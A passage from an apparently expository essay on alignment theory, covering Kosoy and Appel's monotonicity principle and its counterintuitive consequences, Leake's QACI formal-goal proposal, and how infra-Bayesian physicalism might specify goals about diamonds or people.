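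Kosoy and Appel show that any loss function leads to the same decisions as one that never increases when more programs run, so the agent's loss can be assumed to meet this condition. They call it the monotonicity principle. In the comments, Kosoy describes an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. If the loss is 1 when it has neither experience and 0.3 when it is only in the green room, then the loss for the red room alone can't exceed 1, and the loss for both can't exceed 0.3. So even if the red room is a torture chamber, adding it to the world never increases the loss. The worst possible outcome for a selfish agent is death, and for other agents it is the destruction of everything they care about.

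*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a harsher example. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that countless copies of this torture are already happening, perhaps inside quarks. If each further copy adds less harm than the last, one more adds almost nothing. The agent doesn't assume that the ice cream already exists somewhere, because that would be good. It therefore accepts the bargain.

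Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, which they list roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists, and their preferences may need a different theory.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end. It gives some weight to afterlives, so it may rank death above the very worst outcomes.
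- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

They also argue that an AI that followed the principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but if those were the only options, something would already have gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but it would usually have no incentive to. The ice cream critique strongly rejects this kind of reasoning. The reasoning is a weak defence for anyone whose main goal is to prevent suffering, since the agent can't represent that goal at all.

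According to a reply to the critique, the problem comes from the assumption that any computation might be running somewhere. Kosoy and Appel made this assumption because it makes the transform behave well when a description becomes more detailed. The reply includes a conjecture that this behaviour matters for learning, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

The 2025 version drops the assumption and replaces the original rule with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from only those possibilities in which as few programs run as the agent's beliefs allow. In the example, the program now has no chance of running if the agent disconnects the light. An agent that wants the program not to run expects a loss of 0 if it disconnects the light and at least 0.6 if it doesn't, so it disconnects the light.

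This change may spoil the guarantee about more detailed descriptions. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and called it an easy way out for that reason. Under the conservative rule, an agent may conclude that a program isn't running and then discover, in a finer description of the same world, that it is. People revise ordinary beliefs in the same way, and this may be acceptable. But the guarantee was one of the theory's main attractions for anyone worried about ontology shifts, and a maker who wants her agent to prevent suffering may have to give up the guarantee.

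### A goal contained in an answer

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), defines an AI's goal without describing what people value. A person receives a question as a file, thinks about it for some time, and saves an answer as another file. The AI's goal depends on the answer the person would have saved if the question had been different, for example if it had asked what utility function the AI should have. Leake and Persson state the whole plan as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, so in principle the goal is the result of a calculation.

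The calculation uses short programs to find the two files in each candidate world. Suppose the question file contains 1,000 random bits. There are fewer than 2³⁵¹ programs of up to 350 bits, and each has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing the file by accident, so the chance that any of them does is less than 2⁻⁶⁴⁹. A program could also output the file by containing a copy of it, but it would then be about 1,000 bits long and get very little weight. A short program that outputs the file has therefore almost certainly extracted it from the candidate world. This is an advantage over diamonds, because the designers know every bit of the file they are looking for.

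After finding the file, the calculation must replace it and work out what happens next. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a carver, which splits a world into the file and everything else. The carver also returns ways to extract the corresponding data from other worlds and to put different data back. According to the sketch, the extracted data would be "garbage" in most other worlds, but the hope is that the successful cases will outweigh the noise. Using short programs doesn't guarantee this. For instance, a short program might find a backup copy of the question. Replacing the backup would leave the person reading the original question and saving the original answer.

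The goal also depends entirely on the person. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* accepts that QACI gives power to its user, since the aim is for that person's values to take effect. (Orthogonal is the organization where Leake developed the plan.) It considers diamonds a harder target than alignment, because "maximizing diamonds" would need a definition that survives changes in physics. It argues that QACI would produce diamonds if the user wanted them. But the user would first have to write an answer that defines diamonds, and she would need an interpretation map for that. QACI lets her work on that problem but doesn't solve it.

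### Diamonds and minds

Kosoy and Appel describe a way to specify a goal about diamonds. The designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definite meaning, such as classical chemistry or a simple quantum theory. A possible history under that theory counts as real if the universe runs the program that calculates the history from its starting conditions. The loss depends on how much diamond the best of the real histories contains. They don't yet know how to handle theories that involve chance.

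The universe has to run the chosen program, however, and a program that gives nearly the same results is a different program. If the maker uses the physics of 1900, the stones in her laboratory may not count as diamonds, because they don't follow that physics exactly. The commenter on Kosoy's 2015 post had a similar worry about a computer that runs the Game of Life perfectly until a cosmic ray flips a bit. The maker could avoid this problem by choosing the correct physics, but she wanted a goal that she could state without knowing it. Kosoy and Appel say that there is no single right choice of theory and that it is a matter of definition. Their position is consistent, but it requires the maker to decide in advance what she hoped the agent would work out.

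The loss function also counts simulated diamonds, as AIXI-atomic might if it learned its goal from labelled pictures. Exact copies add nothing, because a program is either running or not, and running it twice doesn't change α. Both properties make the loss function a poor fit for someone who wants physical diamonds to sell.

These features look much better when the goal concerns people. Many philosophers think a mind is a computation that could run on neurons or on silicon. If so, a person's experience of warmth is a fact about a program, and it would still be one after physicists replaced caloric with molecules, or molecules with quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel suggest that most human values concern people and their relationships, and might be expressed through a "theory of people" implicit in the brain.

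Nobody has written down a theory of which programs count as a person, and such a theory would have to identify them without listing every detail of a brain. Some philosophers also deny that running a program is enough for experience. Even someone who thinks it is enough may care about more than experiences. For example, if an agent's maker wants a warm room and defines her goal over computations, she has to decide whether the agent may leave the stove unlit and run a program of the same people feeling warm.
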